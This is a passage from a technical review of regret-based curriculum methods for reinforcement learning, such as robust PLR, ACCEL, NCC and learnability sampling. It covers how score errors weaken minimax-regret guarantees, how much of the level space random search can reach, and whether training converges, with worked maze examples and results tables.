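The claim probably comes from the Craftax and *JaxUED* results. Beukman and Foerster co-wrote both papers and the one by Monette and colleagues, so it may also draw on unpublished experience. Of the published results, only Craftax gives the claim much support. The *JaxUED* difference is small and uncertain with up to 60 walls, and it disappears with 25. The two experiments are also not fully independent, because Matthews and colleagues built the Craftax experiment on the JaxUED code.

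Monette and colleagues' own method, NCC, does not clearly follow their advice. It learns how often to draw each level in a buffer, and the student trains only on those draws. New levels are used for scoring, as in robust PLR. In Craftax, however, they found that a fixed set of 4,000 levels worked better than a changing buffer. The levels in that set are not selected by score, and NCC discourages the sampling probabilities from concentrating on a few of them. The student can therefore keep training on levels that a selective buffer would have removed.

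The racing result favours robust PLR, and it is larger and more certain than any of the maze differences. It is a direct test at equal steps, though it comes from one environment and one set of training code. The equal-updates result in the mazes also favours robust PLR, though the reservation about the larger search applies. Together, the experiments do not support a general rule that training on unfiltered levels helps or hurts.

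The choice of test levels explains part of the disagreement. Training on fresh levels helped in Craftax, where the test levels came from the same generator, and hurt on the Formula One circuits, which were harder than the training tracks. The *JaxUED* mazes do not fit this pattern well, because robust PLR had no advantage there even though the test mazes were also unfamiliar. A useful experiment would train each variant once and test it on both ordinary generated levels and the worst solvable levels that a thorough search can find.

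Varying the amount of fresh training would also help, because the published comparisons mostly remove all of it or keep a large share. Monette and colleagues used a replay rate of 0.95 for PLR in one environment and 0.5 in the other two. They treat domain randomization as PLR with a replay rate of zero, which suggests that their PLR students learned from fresh random levels. If so, about 5% of the training in the first environment was on such levels.

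Training on such a small share of fresh levels weakens the equilibrium guarantee only slightly. By the earlier bound of R*/p, a student at equilibrium with p = 0.95 has a worst-case regret at most about 5% above R*. A designer can therefore keep a few fresh levels if they make learning more stable or improve average performance.

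## How errors in estimated regret weaken the guarantee

All the guarantees so far, including the bound of R*/p, assume a teacher that knows the student's true regret on every level. A real curator doesn't, because finding the best possible return would mean solving a separate learning problem for each level. Robust PLR instead ranks levels by a score calculated from the student's episodes, so its guarantee depends on how far that score can be from the true regret.

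### Two substitutes for regret

Jiang and colleagues used two scores in place of regret. Both need the student's value function V, which predicts the discounted reward still to come from a given state. The prediction error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive when a step goes better than predicted. Positive value loss, or PVL, adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero and takes the average:

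PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0).

Here T is the number of steps, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later errors count for less. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the student's predictions with R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on the level so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

In one example episode of three steps, the student predicts 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.7, and its best earlier return on the level is 0.9. With γ and λ both set to 1, the errors from any step onwards add up to the reward the student gets from that step onwards minus its prediction at that step.

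| Last step | Actual reward minus prediction | PVL | R_max minus prediction | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, reward 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Fails, reward 0 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.7 | 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.37 |

If the best possible return is 0.95 and the student averages 0.5, its true regret is 0.45. MaxMC is fairly close to the true regret in both cases. PVL is positive when the student does better than it predicted and zero when the student fails, so it is poorly suited to finding levels where the student does badly. Jiang and colleagues described PVL as highly biased because it depends on the student's current, possibly poor policy, and proposed MaxMC to reduce that bias.

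*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* argues that MaxMC works only when all the reward comes at the last step. This is true of the formula that averages over time steps. Halfway round a track worth 900 points, a perfect driver predicts another 450, and the formula would count the 450 already earned as regret. For tasks with frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues therefore used only the first prediction, R_max − V(s₀).

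### What an error costs

The following derivation is original here. Suppose the score S(θ) never differs from the student's true regret by more than e on any level in Θ. The curator picks a level θ₁ with the highest score, while θ₂ is the level where the student's regret is really highest. Then

Regret(θ₁) ≥ S(θ₁) − e ≥ S(θ₂) − e ≥ Regret(θ₂) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because θ₁ has the highest score. The same is true on average if the curator mixes several levels that tie for the highest score. The teacher's shortfall is therefore at most 2e. If the student plays a best response to the levels it gets, the two-shortfall bound gives

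worst-case regret ≤ R* + 2e.

In the three-policy table, a student that always dashes has a regret of 0 in open rooms and 60 in winding mazes. Suppose both get a score of 30, so that e is 30. The curator may then replay open rooms forever, so the student has no reason to stop dashing and its worst-case regret stays at 60, within the bound of 24 + 60 = 84. If both errors were smaller than 30, winding mazes would score higher and the curator would choose them.

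The only errors that enter the derivation are how much the score overestimates regret on the levels the curator picks and how much it underestimates regret on the worst level. Overestimating regret by the same amount on every level does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking.

### Mazes that the student has never solved

Suppose the shortest route through a maze takes 10 of the 250 allowed steps, so the best possible return is 0.964. If the student has never reached the goal there, R_max is 0. Once it has learned to expect no return from such mazes, V is also close to 0, and so are both MaxMC and PVL. But the student's true regret is 0.964, so the error e is at least about 0.96. The bound then guarantees nothing, because 2e is greater than 1, the largest possible regret when returns run from 0 to 1.

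MaxMC can rank this maze below one that the student has mastered. If the student predicts 0.3 at every step and then fails, the score is −0.3. Robust PLR does not train on fresh levels, so the student cannot train on that maze to correct its prediction unless the maze enters the buffer.

The same problem affects mazes that the student solves occasionally. Suppose it solves one maze on a fifth of its attempts. Each success earns the best possible return of 0.9, and the student correctly predicts an average return of 0.18. The student's true regret is 0.72. If the first attempt succeeds, the MaxMC score is also 0.72, but four times out of five the first attempt fails and the score is −0.18. If the buffer is full of levels with positive scores, the curator will then discard the maze.

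A student earns no reward in a maze with no route to the goal or in a solvable maze that it never solves, so a score based only on its rewards cannot rank one above the other. The curator needs other evidence that a maze is solvable, such as a route found by search or a second student that reaches the goal. In PAIRED, the antagonist is that second student.

### Lucky returns and long routes

The opposite error, overestimating regret, arises in environments with random outcomes. Suppose a level gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the student does. Every policy has an expected return of 0.1, so regret is always zero. But after one lucky episode, R_max is 1 and MaxMC is 0.9. The student has a 65% chance of at least one lucky episode in 10 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. Because R_max never falls, the score stays high and the curator keeps choosing a level on which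 the student can't improve.

PVL is less vulnerable because it uses only the latest episode. If the student correctly predicts an average return of 0.1, PVL is 0.9 after a lucky episode and 0 after any other, so it averages 0.09. PAIRED has a milder form of the problem, since it takes the antagonist's highest return from several attempts.

Even without randomness, MaxMC can be positive when regret is zero. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes R_max as an undiscounted return, whereas V predicts discounted reward. Suppose a student always takes the shortest route through a maze and predicts its rewards perfectly. With the paper's discount factor for mazes, 0.995, MaxMC is about 0.04 if the route takes 20 steps and 0.13 if it takes 100, although regret is zero in both cases. A mastered maze with a long route can therefore rank above a solvable maze that the student has never solved.

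### How the scores compare with success rates

Suppose, as an idealized case, that a level is solvable, success gives a reward of 1, and the student correctly predicts its success rate q throughout the episode. With no discounting and λ = 1, the student's regret is 1 − q. After the student first solves the level, MaxMC is also 1 − q. PVL is 1 − q after each success and 0 after each failure, so its average is q(1 − q). MaxMC should therefore fall as the student improves, while PVL should be highest on levels the student solves half the time.

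*No Regrets* compared this kind of expectation with a trained student's actual scores in JaxNav, an environment where a simulated robot uses laser range readings to steer around obstacles. The student had trained with PLR and MaxMC. The researchers collected 2,500 random levels on which its success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then calculated both scores on each level.

MaxMC correlated slightly positively with success rate, so it tended to be higher where regret was lower. PVL correlated weakly with q(1 − q), but it varied so much that many solved levels also scored highly. The researchers suspect that poor value predictions caused these errors, because the student saw too little of its surroundings to predict its reward well. The idealized case supports this explanation, since with accurate predictions MaxMC would have correctly ranked all levels with at least one success.

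The contents of the level buffers support the same conclusion. The table gives averages over training for several methods, including Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which *No Regrets* introduced. SFL ranks levels by q(1 − q), which the paper calls learnability and which has a maximum of 0.25.

| Levels in the buffer | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
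| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The students in the first four rows had already mastered most of the levels in their buffers, although the tests on difficult levels showed that they had not mastered everything outside them. Learnability was also low among the 50 levels with the highest PVL or MaxMC scores, so a curator that favours the top of its ranking would not have avoided the problem.

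### What happened with a better score

*No Regrets* also tested whether regret is a good objective when the curator can measure it. The test used a method called Perfect Regret, which replaced SFL's score with the student's failure rate, 1 − q, and received only solvable levels. In JaxNav with a single robot, Perfect Regret was the only method that matched SFL on both difficult random levels and a hand-designed test set. With unsolvable levels included, the same score performed poorly because it ranked them highest.

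This is good evidence that the estimates, rather than the regret objective, limited the other methods. The name Perfect Regret is slightly inaccurate, however, because failure rate ignores speed. A student that always takes 240 steps to solve a maze that could be solved in 10 has a failure rate of zero, but its regret under the maze reward used earlier is about 0.83.

SFL and Perfect Regret also differ from PLR in how they find levels. SFL runs the current policy on thousands of random levels at regular intervals and trains on those with the highest scores, in some environments alongside random levels. This more thorough search might have explained its success, so the researchers also tested PVL in SFL and learnability in PLR and ACCEL. Learnability did better than MaxMC in PLR and ACCEL, and better than PVL in SFL. The score therefore mattered even when the search procedure stayed the same.

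Another variant of SFL scored levels by approximate regret if the student had solved them at least once and gave all others a score of zero, so it needed no separate check for solvability. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with millions of sets of rules and goals.

### Testing on the worst levels

The α-CVaR test from *No Regrets* reports a student's success rate on its worst α% of solvable levels. It is named after conditional value at risk, a finance measure of the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, ran the student ten times on each and picked out the worst α%. They then ran the student again on those levels and reported only the new results.

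The second run keeps bad luck from being mistaken for weakness. Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time on every level and attempts each level ten times. By chance, it will fail four or more attempts on slightly over 1% of levels, and its average success rate on the worst 1% will look like about 58%. On a second run of those same levels, the average returns to about 90%.

In single-robot JaxNav, the methods performed similarly when α was 100%, which includes all the sampled levels, but SFL did better than the replay methods over a wide range of smaller α. In mazes with up to 60 walls, most methods also had similar results on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was clearly better on the worst random mazes. An average success rate or a small test set would not have shown these differences.

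In mazes with half as many walls, all the methods performed similarly, although the versions that train only on curated levels did slightly better than the rest at low α. In JaxNav, SFL kept its advantage even with fewer obstacles.

These results count against the claim that a minimax-regret objective made the replay students robust, because SFL has no such objective, yet its students did better on their worst levels. The comparison is weaker evidence against the theorem itself, because PLR and ACCEL were not maximizing true regret.

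### Why learnability has no minimax guarantee

The argument for learnability is that a student improves most on levels it sometimes solves. In the score q(1 − q), q is the student's chance of completing a successful episode it can learn from, and 1 − q is how much it could still improve. *No Regrets* limits the method to deterministic tasks that the student either solves or fails, and suggests using the variance of returns for other tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted the same score to choose levels for replay.

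A teacher that maximizes learnability plays a different game from one that maximizes regret. On any level, return plus regret equals the best possible return, whatever the student does, so the original game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Return plus learnability is q + q(1 − q), where q is the student's success rate, so it depends on the student's policy. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the student's payoff increases and the teacher's also rises, from 0.09 to 0.25. Their interests conflict only when q is above 0.5, so the minimax theorem does not apply.

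An equilibrium of this game can leave the student with very high regret. Suppose the levels are the two T-shaped mazes and a third, solvable maze that the student never solves. The teacher draws the T-shaped mazes equally often, and the student turns left half the time. The student's success rate in each T-shaped maze is 0.5, so learnability is 0.25 in those mazes and 0 in the third. The teacher gains nothing by switching to the third maze, and the student cannot do better on the levels it gets. The student's worst-case regret is 1, though R* is 0.5 if some policy can solve the third maze without doing worse in the other two. A teacher that scored levels by true regret would choose the third maze.

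The CVaR results show that learnability can still be a good training signal. But they are the only evidence of its robustness, since no equilibrium theorem guarantees it.

### Adding errors about the environment

TRACED keeps the replay and editing loop of ACCEL but changes the score. Cho and colleagues split regret at a single step into three parts: an error in the estimated value, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. They argue that PVL captures only the first. To capture some of the third, they train a separate network to predict the next observation and add its average error over the episode:

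score = PVL + α × prediction error.

The weight α is 1 for mazes and 1.5 for a two-legged walking robot. The method also gives a level extra priority if replaying it was followed by a fall in the scores of the levels replayed next. The researchers call this effect co-learnability and treat it as a sign that practice on one level helps with others.

After 10,000 updates, TRACED students succeeded in 66% of attempts at 12 unfamiliar types of maze, compared with 54% for ACCEL students and 45% for robust PLR students. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and robust PLR reached 65%, so TRACED achieved about the same result as robust PLR in half as many updates.

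It is harder to tell which change was responsible, because two experiments gave different results about which addition matters more. In the first, removing the prediction error lowered the mean solve rate from 0.70 to 0.40, while removing co-learnability gave 0.65. In the second, setting the prediction error's weight to zero, which should have the same effect as removing it, gave 0.60, while removing co-learnability gave 0.50.

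Cho and colleagues prove that the prediction error is an upper bound on one component of the gap in future value, but this does not make the whole score close to regret. The student doesn't use the prediction network to choose its actions, so it may act perfectly on a level where the network predicts badly. An unfamiliar sealed maze could also get a high score because the network predicts badly there. The added term might help the curator select some solvable but unsolved mazes that PVL alone would miss, but it cannot distinguish them from sealed ones. They also acknowledge that the term becomes noisy when the environment is highly random.

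The 2e bound would apply if the full priority, including co-learnability, stayed within e of true regret. TRACED does not ensure this, and its prediction error is not in units of reward. TRACED may well produce a better curriculum than ACCEL, but its guarantee is no stronger.

### Looking for disappointing episodes

Maximized negative advantage, or MNA, the score in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, has a closer connection to regret. Suppose the environment is deterministic and V is exactly right. If the student passes through a state from which it would earn 0.7 on average, some policy can earn at least 0.7 on that level by repeating the same actions up to that state and then acting as the student would. The best return is therefore at least

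V_max = max over t of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{t−1}r_{t−1} + γᵗV(s_t)),

and the student's regret is at least V_max − V(s₀).

In the earlier three-step episode, the student predicted 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. If it then failed, V_max is 0.7 and the lower bound on regret is 0.2. The score that the researchers use in training compares the best prospect during the episode with what actually happened. It combines these comparisons over different numbers of steps and averages the results over the episode. With λ = 1, where only the complete outcome counts, the failed episode scores 0.7 and the successful one 0. PVL ranks them in the opposite order, giving 0 for the failure and 0.27 for the success.

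If V is too optimistic, a sealed maze can get a positive regret score, because V predicts that the student will reach a goal that it cannot reach. To prevent this, the researchers set the score to zero on any level that the student has never solved. This also gives zero to every solvable maze that the student has never solved, so e can still be close to 1.

The researchers tested MNA in ordinary mazes, mazes with a locked door and a key, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The figures are mean solve rates on hand-designed levels.

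| Training method | Score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| PLR | PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

In the mazes with a key, PLR did much worse than random training when it used either of the older scores, and much better when it used MNA. A bad score can therefore be worse than having no curator. SFL reached 0.68 in these mazes, so learnability was not the best choice in every task either. But in Sokoban, MNA was no better than MaxMC when used with PLR, and far worse when used with ACCEL. The researchers suggest that MaxMC may work better where a large share of the solvable random levels are already difficult.

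If V were exact and the environment deterministic, a curator could score levels by V_max − V(s₀), which would never overestimate regret. The teacher's shortfall would then be at most the amount by which this score underestimated regret on the worst level. The score used in training compares V_max with a single episode, so it can exceed the student's average regret. In a random environment, a lucky transition can also raise V_max above what any policy could earn on average.

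Researchers could test these scores directly in mazes. A search over positions and directions finds the shortest route, which gives the best possible return, and repeated attempts give the student's average return. Researchers could then measure e on a sample of levels, including solvable ones that the student has never solved. Solve rates on test levels are a less direct check, because a student can do well on all of them while its curator gives a score of zero to the maze where its regret is highest.

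## Whether the right levels are found and training converges

Even with perfect regret scores, robust PLR's minimax-regret guarantee covers only the levels its search can reach, and it holds only if training on those levels converges to an equilibrium.

### How much a random search can find

The main maze runs of Jiang and colleagues lasted 250 million steps, with at most 250 steps per episode. If every episode ran to the limit, a run would contain a million episodes, and at a replay rate of 0.5 about 500,000 of them would use fresh mazes. Suppose a certain kind of maze makes up a fraction f of the generator's output. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is

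(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn).

For a kind of maze that comes up once in a million, fn is 0.5 and the chance of never generating one is about 61%. The last column of the table uses 50,000 fresh mazes, the number generated at a replay rate of 0.95.

| Frequency | Expected number in 500,000 mazes | Chance of none in 500,000 | Chance of none in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | Practically 0 | 0.7% |
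| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 95% | 99.5% |

Episodes end early when the student reaches the goal, so a real run draws more mazes than this. If episodes averaged 50 steps, the run would draw 2.5 million fresh mazes, and the 61% would fall to 8%.

But the maze also has to enter the buffer. In an earlier example, the student solved a maze on a fifth of its attempts, and the curator would usually discard the maze after a failure. If only one draw in five puts the maze in the buffer, a 1-in-100,000 maze has a 37% chance of never entering it, rather than 0.7%.

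These frequencies must refer to kinds of maze. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to place 25 walls on 169 tiles, so almost every individual maze is missing from every run. Missing one does no harm if the buffer contains another on which the student has similar regret.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, random search with a curator did better than a trained generator. They infer that regret may have a low effective dimensionality in some environments, meaning that it depends on only a few features of a level. If regret in a maze depended only on the length of the route and the number of dead ends, for example, a random search would need to find the right combinations of those two numbers and could ignore the exact position of each wall. This evidence is indirect because the generator learned poorly, so doing better than it does not show how close the search came to the highest-regret mazes.

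Random sampling can support a weaker guarantee than minimax regret. Suppose the trained student is frozen and tested on n fresh levels, and its regret never exceeds some value r. By the statistical rule of three, we can then be 95% confident that levels with regret above r make up less than about 3/n of the generator's output. For 500,000 levels, that is six in a million. The student's regret on those rare levels could still be arbitrarily high. The fresh levels played during training cannot serve as this sample because the student was still changing.

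### When the hardest levels are rare

For example, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* used mazes in which the generator places a key and a locked door at random. In most of these mazes, the student can ignore both and walk to the goal. It needs the key only when walls cut off the goal and the door is the only way through. Few random mazes are like this, and those few are potentially the hardest to learn.

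On 13-by-13 training mazes, replay did well with the score introduced in that paper. When students trained on 17-by-17 and 21-by-21 mazes and were tested on the same hand-designed levels, all the methods did worse. PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a trained generator called DEGen, although all three used the same score.

DEGen builds a level while the student explores it, generating only the parts that come into the student's view. Its generator therefore receives rewards throughout the episode, unlike PAIRED's. Training takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and the comparison matched the number of student updates, not computing time.

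The researchers conclude that random generation fails in larger environments because useful levels become too hard to sample. This is plausible, since a barrier that separates the start from the goal needs more walls in the right places on a larger grid. However, they report test scores but not how many mazes that required the key entered each buffer. That count would show whether the buffers held too few of these mazes or the agents failed to learn from them.

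ACCEL's edits can in principle find levels that random sampling would miss. If a hard maze needs three independent features, each present in 1% of random mazes, only one random maze in a million has all three. Random edits can add the features one at a time if the buffer keeps mazes with one feature and then mazes with two. But this works only if a maze with one feature already has a high score. A key and a door don't make a maze harder if the student can walk around the door, so they don't raise the maze's score until the barrier containing the door is nearly complete.

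### Levels that the designer left out

Sampling can only find levels that the designer's parameters can describe. A maze that fills a 13-by-13 grid with one-tile corridors needs about 72 walls, so a limit of 25 or even 50 walls puts it outside Θ. A student with the lowest possible worst-case regret over Θ may still fail in that maze.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not expect their methods to produce robust students for a target domain that the free parameters fail to match. They describe choosing the parameters as a difficult problem in its own right and a potential point of failure, although one that affects any attempt to train robust policies. In their view, the advantage of the UPOMDP is that the designer must write the choice down.

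Adding parameters has drawbacks too. If Θ grows, R* stays the same or rises, because the maximum is taken over more levels. With only the T-shaped maze that has its goal on the left, R* is 0, and adding the maze with its goal on the right raises it to 0.5. A larger Θ also spreads the same number of random draws over more kinds of level. The designer therefore has to choose, without guidance from the theory, between a strong guarantee over few situations and a weaker one over many.

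### When an equilibrium exists

Every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomize, and Beukman and colleagues restrict their proofs to finite, discrete problems. The maze game meets this condition because it has finitely many levels and observations, and its episodes are limited to 250 steps. The number of deterministic policies to randomize over is therefore finite, though huge.

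A neural network may not be able to reproduce every mixture of those policies. Suppose a student without memory passes two junctions that look identical. It has to turn left at both in level A and right at both in level B, and success earns a reward of 1. If it turns left with probability q at each junction, its chance of success is q² in A and (1 − q)² in B.

This student's worst-case regret is lowest at q = 0.5, where its regret is 0.75 in both levels. This is not an equilibrium, because if the teacher draws A and B equally often, the student succeeds a quarter of the time but would succeed half the time by always turning left. The teacher would then switch to B, and the student would do better by always turning right. The student's best response to any mixture of levels is to turn the same way every time, so the game has no equilibrium.

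A student that remembers its first turn avoids the problem, because it can choose a direction at random, repeat it at the second junction and succeed half the time in each level. The maze students of Jiang and colleagues had memory, but the underlying difficulty remains, since averaging the weights of two networks does not produce a student that behaves like one of them half the time and like the other the rest of the time.

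Monette and colleagues base their criticism of the earlier theory on this gap. Dennis and colleagues analysed PAIRED as a table of payoffs for finitely many policies, but PAIRED trains the weights of neural networks. As a function of those weights, the objective is non-convex for the student, so a policy that no small change improves may still be far from the best one. The generator has the same problem. The minimax theorem does not apply to such an objective, and Monette and colleagues consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely.

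Newer guarantees can still depend on an assumed equilibrium. *SPADE* (2026) describes a game between an environment designer and a reasoning agent, and proves that at any equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the agent is optimal in every environment. The proof that such equilibria exist assumes that a single policy is optimal in every environment, which is not true of the T-shaped mazes.

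### What cycling would look like

Even when an equilibrium exists, learning can move around it or away from it. In the T-shaped mazes, write the student's chance of going left as 0.5 + u and the teacher's chance of putting the goal on the right as 0.5 + v. The expected regret is then 0.5 + 2uv. If the student reduces it and the teacher increases it, with simultaneous gradient steps of size η, the updates are

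u ← u − 2ηv and v ← v + 2ηu.

Each update multiplies u² + v², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 + 4η². With η = 0.05, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 updates, and the distance grows by about 37% per circuit. After about five circuits, a student that starts out going left 60% of the time will swing between almost always going left and almost always going right.

The average behaviour of both the student and the teacher stays near an even split. But a designer who stops training at an unlucky moment gets a student whose worst-case regret is close to 1 instead of 0.5.

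If training cycles in a real run, the student would get better on one group of levels while getting worse on another, then the reverse, and the score ranking would change accordingly. A progressing curriculum can look similar, since regret also falls when the student masters one kind of level and rises when the teacher finds a harder one. Testing the current student on old levels can distinguish the two cases. Its returns there should stay steady if the curriculum is progressing and fall repeatedly if training is cycling.

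Jiang and colleagues observed that the return of PAIRED's generator oscillated mildly, falling as the protagonist adapted and rising when the generator found new weaknesses. Their plots do not test the protagonist on earlier mazes, so the oscillation could occur whether the protagonist kept or lost its ability to solve them.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* states that its results for robust PLR hold at a Nash equilibrium and that it has no guarantee of reaching one. Its abstract nevertheless claims that ignoring uncurated levels can improve convergence to Nash equilibria. The proofs do not support this claim, because they compare the student's regret at the equilibria of different games and do not analyse how training moves towards any of them.

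### Averages and final policies

Convergence is easier to prove for the average of all the strategies a player has used. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves such a result for a related game between a model of an environment and a critic that looks for its errors. The result requires both players to use algorithms whose accumulated regret (here, regret about learning over time) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The averaged strategies then approach an equilibrium at a rate given by the sum of the two accumulated regrets divided by T. If each regret grows like √T, the error shrinks like 1/√T.

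The proof requires a game that is convex for one player and concave for the other, and this condition fails when the student is a neural network. To use an average of past students, a designer would also have to keep old copies of the network and pick one at random before each episode.

A stronger kind of result concerns the last strategy, which is the one a designer would normally keep. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains one by dividing training into phases. In each phase, a player uses strategies close to the average of what its learning algorithm has recommended so far, so if that average approaches an equilibrium, the play does too. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. "Bilinear" means that the payoff is linear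 in each player's strategy, which holds in the T-shaped mazes but not for the weights of a network.

### A method that provably converges to something

Monette and colleagues accept that the student's side of the problem is non-convex and make the teacher's side as simple as they can. In the theoretical version of their method, NCC (for NonConvex-Concave), the teacher has a fixed buffer of N levels. Its strategy is a list of probabilities y₁ to y_N, one for each level. If x stands for the student's weights and s(x, i) for its score on level i, the problem is

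min over x of max over y of Σᵢ yᵢ s(x, i) + αH(y), where H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ.

H is the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when all levels are equally likely and zero when one level has all the probability. The positive number α sets how much the teacher gains from spreading its choices.

The entropy term gives the teacher exactly one best response, which changes smoothly as the student learns. In this response, yᵢ is proportional to e^(sᵢ/α), although the theorem also sets a minimum probability for each level, which alters the formula slightly. Without the term, the teacher's best response is to put all the probability on the level with the highest score, and a tiny change in scores can switch it to a different level. For three levels with regrets of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, α = 0.5 gives probabilities of 59%, 26% and 15%, while α = 0.05 gives the first level more than 99.9%.

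Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. It draws a batch of levels from y, and the student plays them.
2. It scores the current student on every level in the buffer.
3. The student's weights take a small gradient step towards a lower objective.
4. The teacher's probabilities take a much larger gradient step towards a higher one, and the algorithm moves them to the nearest valid distribution.

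The difference in step size keeps the teacher close to its best response while the student changes slowly. In the T-shaped mazes, this removes the cycle. When u is small, the teacher's best response is v ≈ u/(2α), so the student's update becomes

u ← (1 − η/α)u,

where η is now the student's step size. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.2, each update takes the student about a quarter of the remaining way to an even split. The teacher puts the goal on the right only slightly too often, and the student corrects itself before the teacher has driven it to an extreme.

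### The theorem and its conditions

The convergence theorem has several assumptions.

- There are finitely many levels, episodes have a maximum length, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The student keeps at least a probability ζ of taking each action, and its behaviour changes smoothly with its weights.
- The teacher keeps at least a probability ξ on each level.
- The teacher's score is the true regret or the student's return with the sign reversed, so that the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

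Let ℓ limit how quickly the objective's gradient can change, and let Δ be the difference between the first student and the best one in the maximized objective. Write σ² for a bound on the gradient noise. The student's step size has to be of order α²/ℓ³, the teacher's of order 1/ℓ, and the batch of episodes per level of order σ²ℓ/(αε²), or 1 if that is larger. Then at least one student during training is ε-stationary, meaning that the gradient of the maximized objective is smaller than ε there. The number of rounds needed is at most of order

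Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴).

This bound is too large to serve as a training budget. The formula for ℓ in the paper includes the square of the maximum episode length divided by ζ, among other terms. With episodes of 250 steps, returns up to 1, ζ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and smoothness constants of 1, ℓ is about 21 million. For ε = 0.1, the bound then exceeds 10²⁷ rounds, and the student's step size is around 10⁻²⁵, apart from constant factors. Monette and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 in their maze experiments. The theorem rules out cycling forever without coming near a stationary student, but it gives no useful estimate of how long it takes to get near one.

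### How far this is from a minimax-regret policy

The student and the teacher's best response to it form what Monette and colleagues call a first-order Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain much by following its gradient. NCC's teacher also has little to gain from switching to any other strategy, because its objective has a single peak. The student, however, may still have a much better strategy that it can't reach by following its gradient.

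Suppose the buffer contains one level, which the student solves only by making ten correct choices in a row. If it makes each choice correctly with probability q, its chance of success is q¹⁰. At q = 0.1, the student almost never succeeds, so its regret is close to 1, while a policy with q = 1 would have zero regret. But the gradient at q = 0.1 is 10q⁹ = 10⁻⁸, so the student counts as stationary for any practical ε.

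In the two-shortfall bound, the theorem controls the teacher's shortfall on the buffer but not the student's. The entropy term can add to the teacher's shortfall. At the teacher's best response, ignoring the minimum probabilities, the average score plus αH(y) is at least the highest score. Since H(y) is at most log N, the teacher's shortfall on the buffer can be as large as α log N. (This calculation does not come from the paper.) With 4,000 levels and α = 0.032, the setting for NCC with regret in the maze experiments, that is 0.27, which is large when returns run from 0 to 1. A smaller α reduces the shortfall but increases the number of rounds in the bound.

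The theorem also applies to the best iterate, which is some student that appeared during training and may not be the last. Identifying it would require measuring the gradient of the maximized objective throughout training. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the last student to future work.

Finally, NCC uses a fixed buffer of levels. A result for all of Θ would require putting every level in the buffer, and the algorithm scores every level in every round. NCC therefore addresses cycling but doesn't solve the problem of finding the right levels.

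### What the practical version did

The version of NCC that produced the main results drops most of the theorem's conditions because they made performance worse. Monette and colleagues list the differences.

| | Theorem | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Student's gradient | A simple unbiased estimate | Any estimate (the experiments used PPO, a common learning algorithm) |
| Updates per batch | One | Any number |
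| Buffer | Fixed | New high-scoring levels may enter |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient steps | Any |
| Score | Regret or reversed return | Any, including learnability |
| Network | Smooth activation functions | Any activation functions |

They tested it in three environments with ten runs per method.

In Minigrid mazes with up to 60 walls, NCC could use the true regret as its score. Its students improved on earlier methods on the standard test mazes and did much better than those of any other method on the worst solvable mazes (the CVaR test). PLR did no better with the true regret than with MaxMC, so a better score alone does not explain NCC's advantage. The way NCC turns scores into probabilities probably matters as well. This experiment comes closest to the theorem, although it used PPO and a changing buffer.

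NCC had its largest lead over earlier methods in XLand-Minigrid, but only with learnability as the score, which does not give a zero-sum game. These runs also used an entropy weight α of zero, which removes the single peak that the convergence proof depends on, and the algorithm tried 8,192 new levels in each round. The result supports learning the sampling probabilities by gradient steps, but it is not evidence for the theorem.

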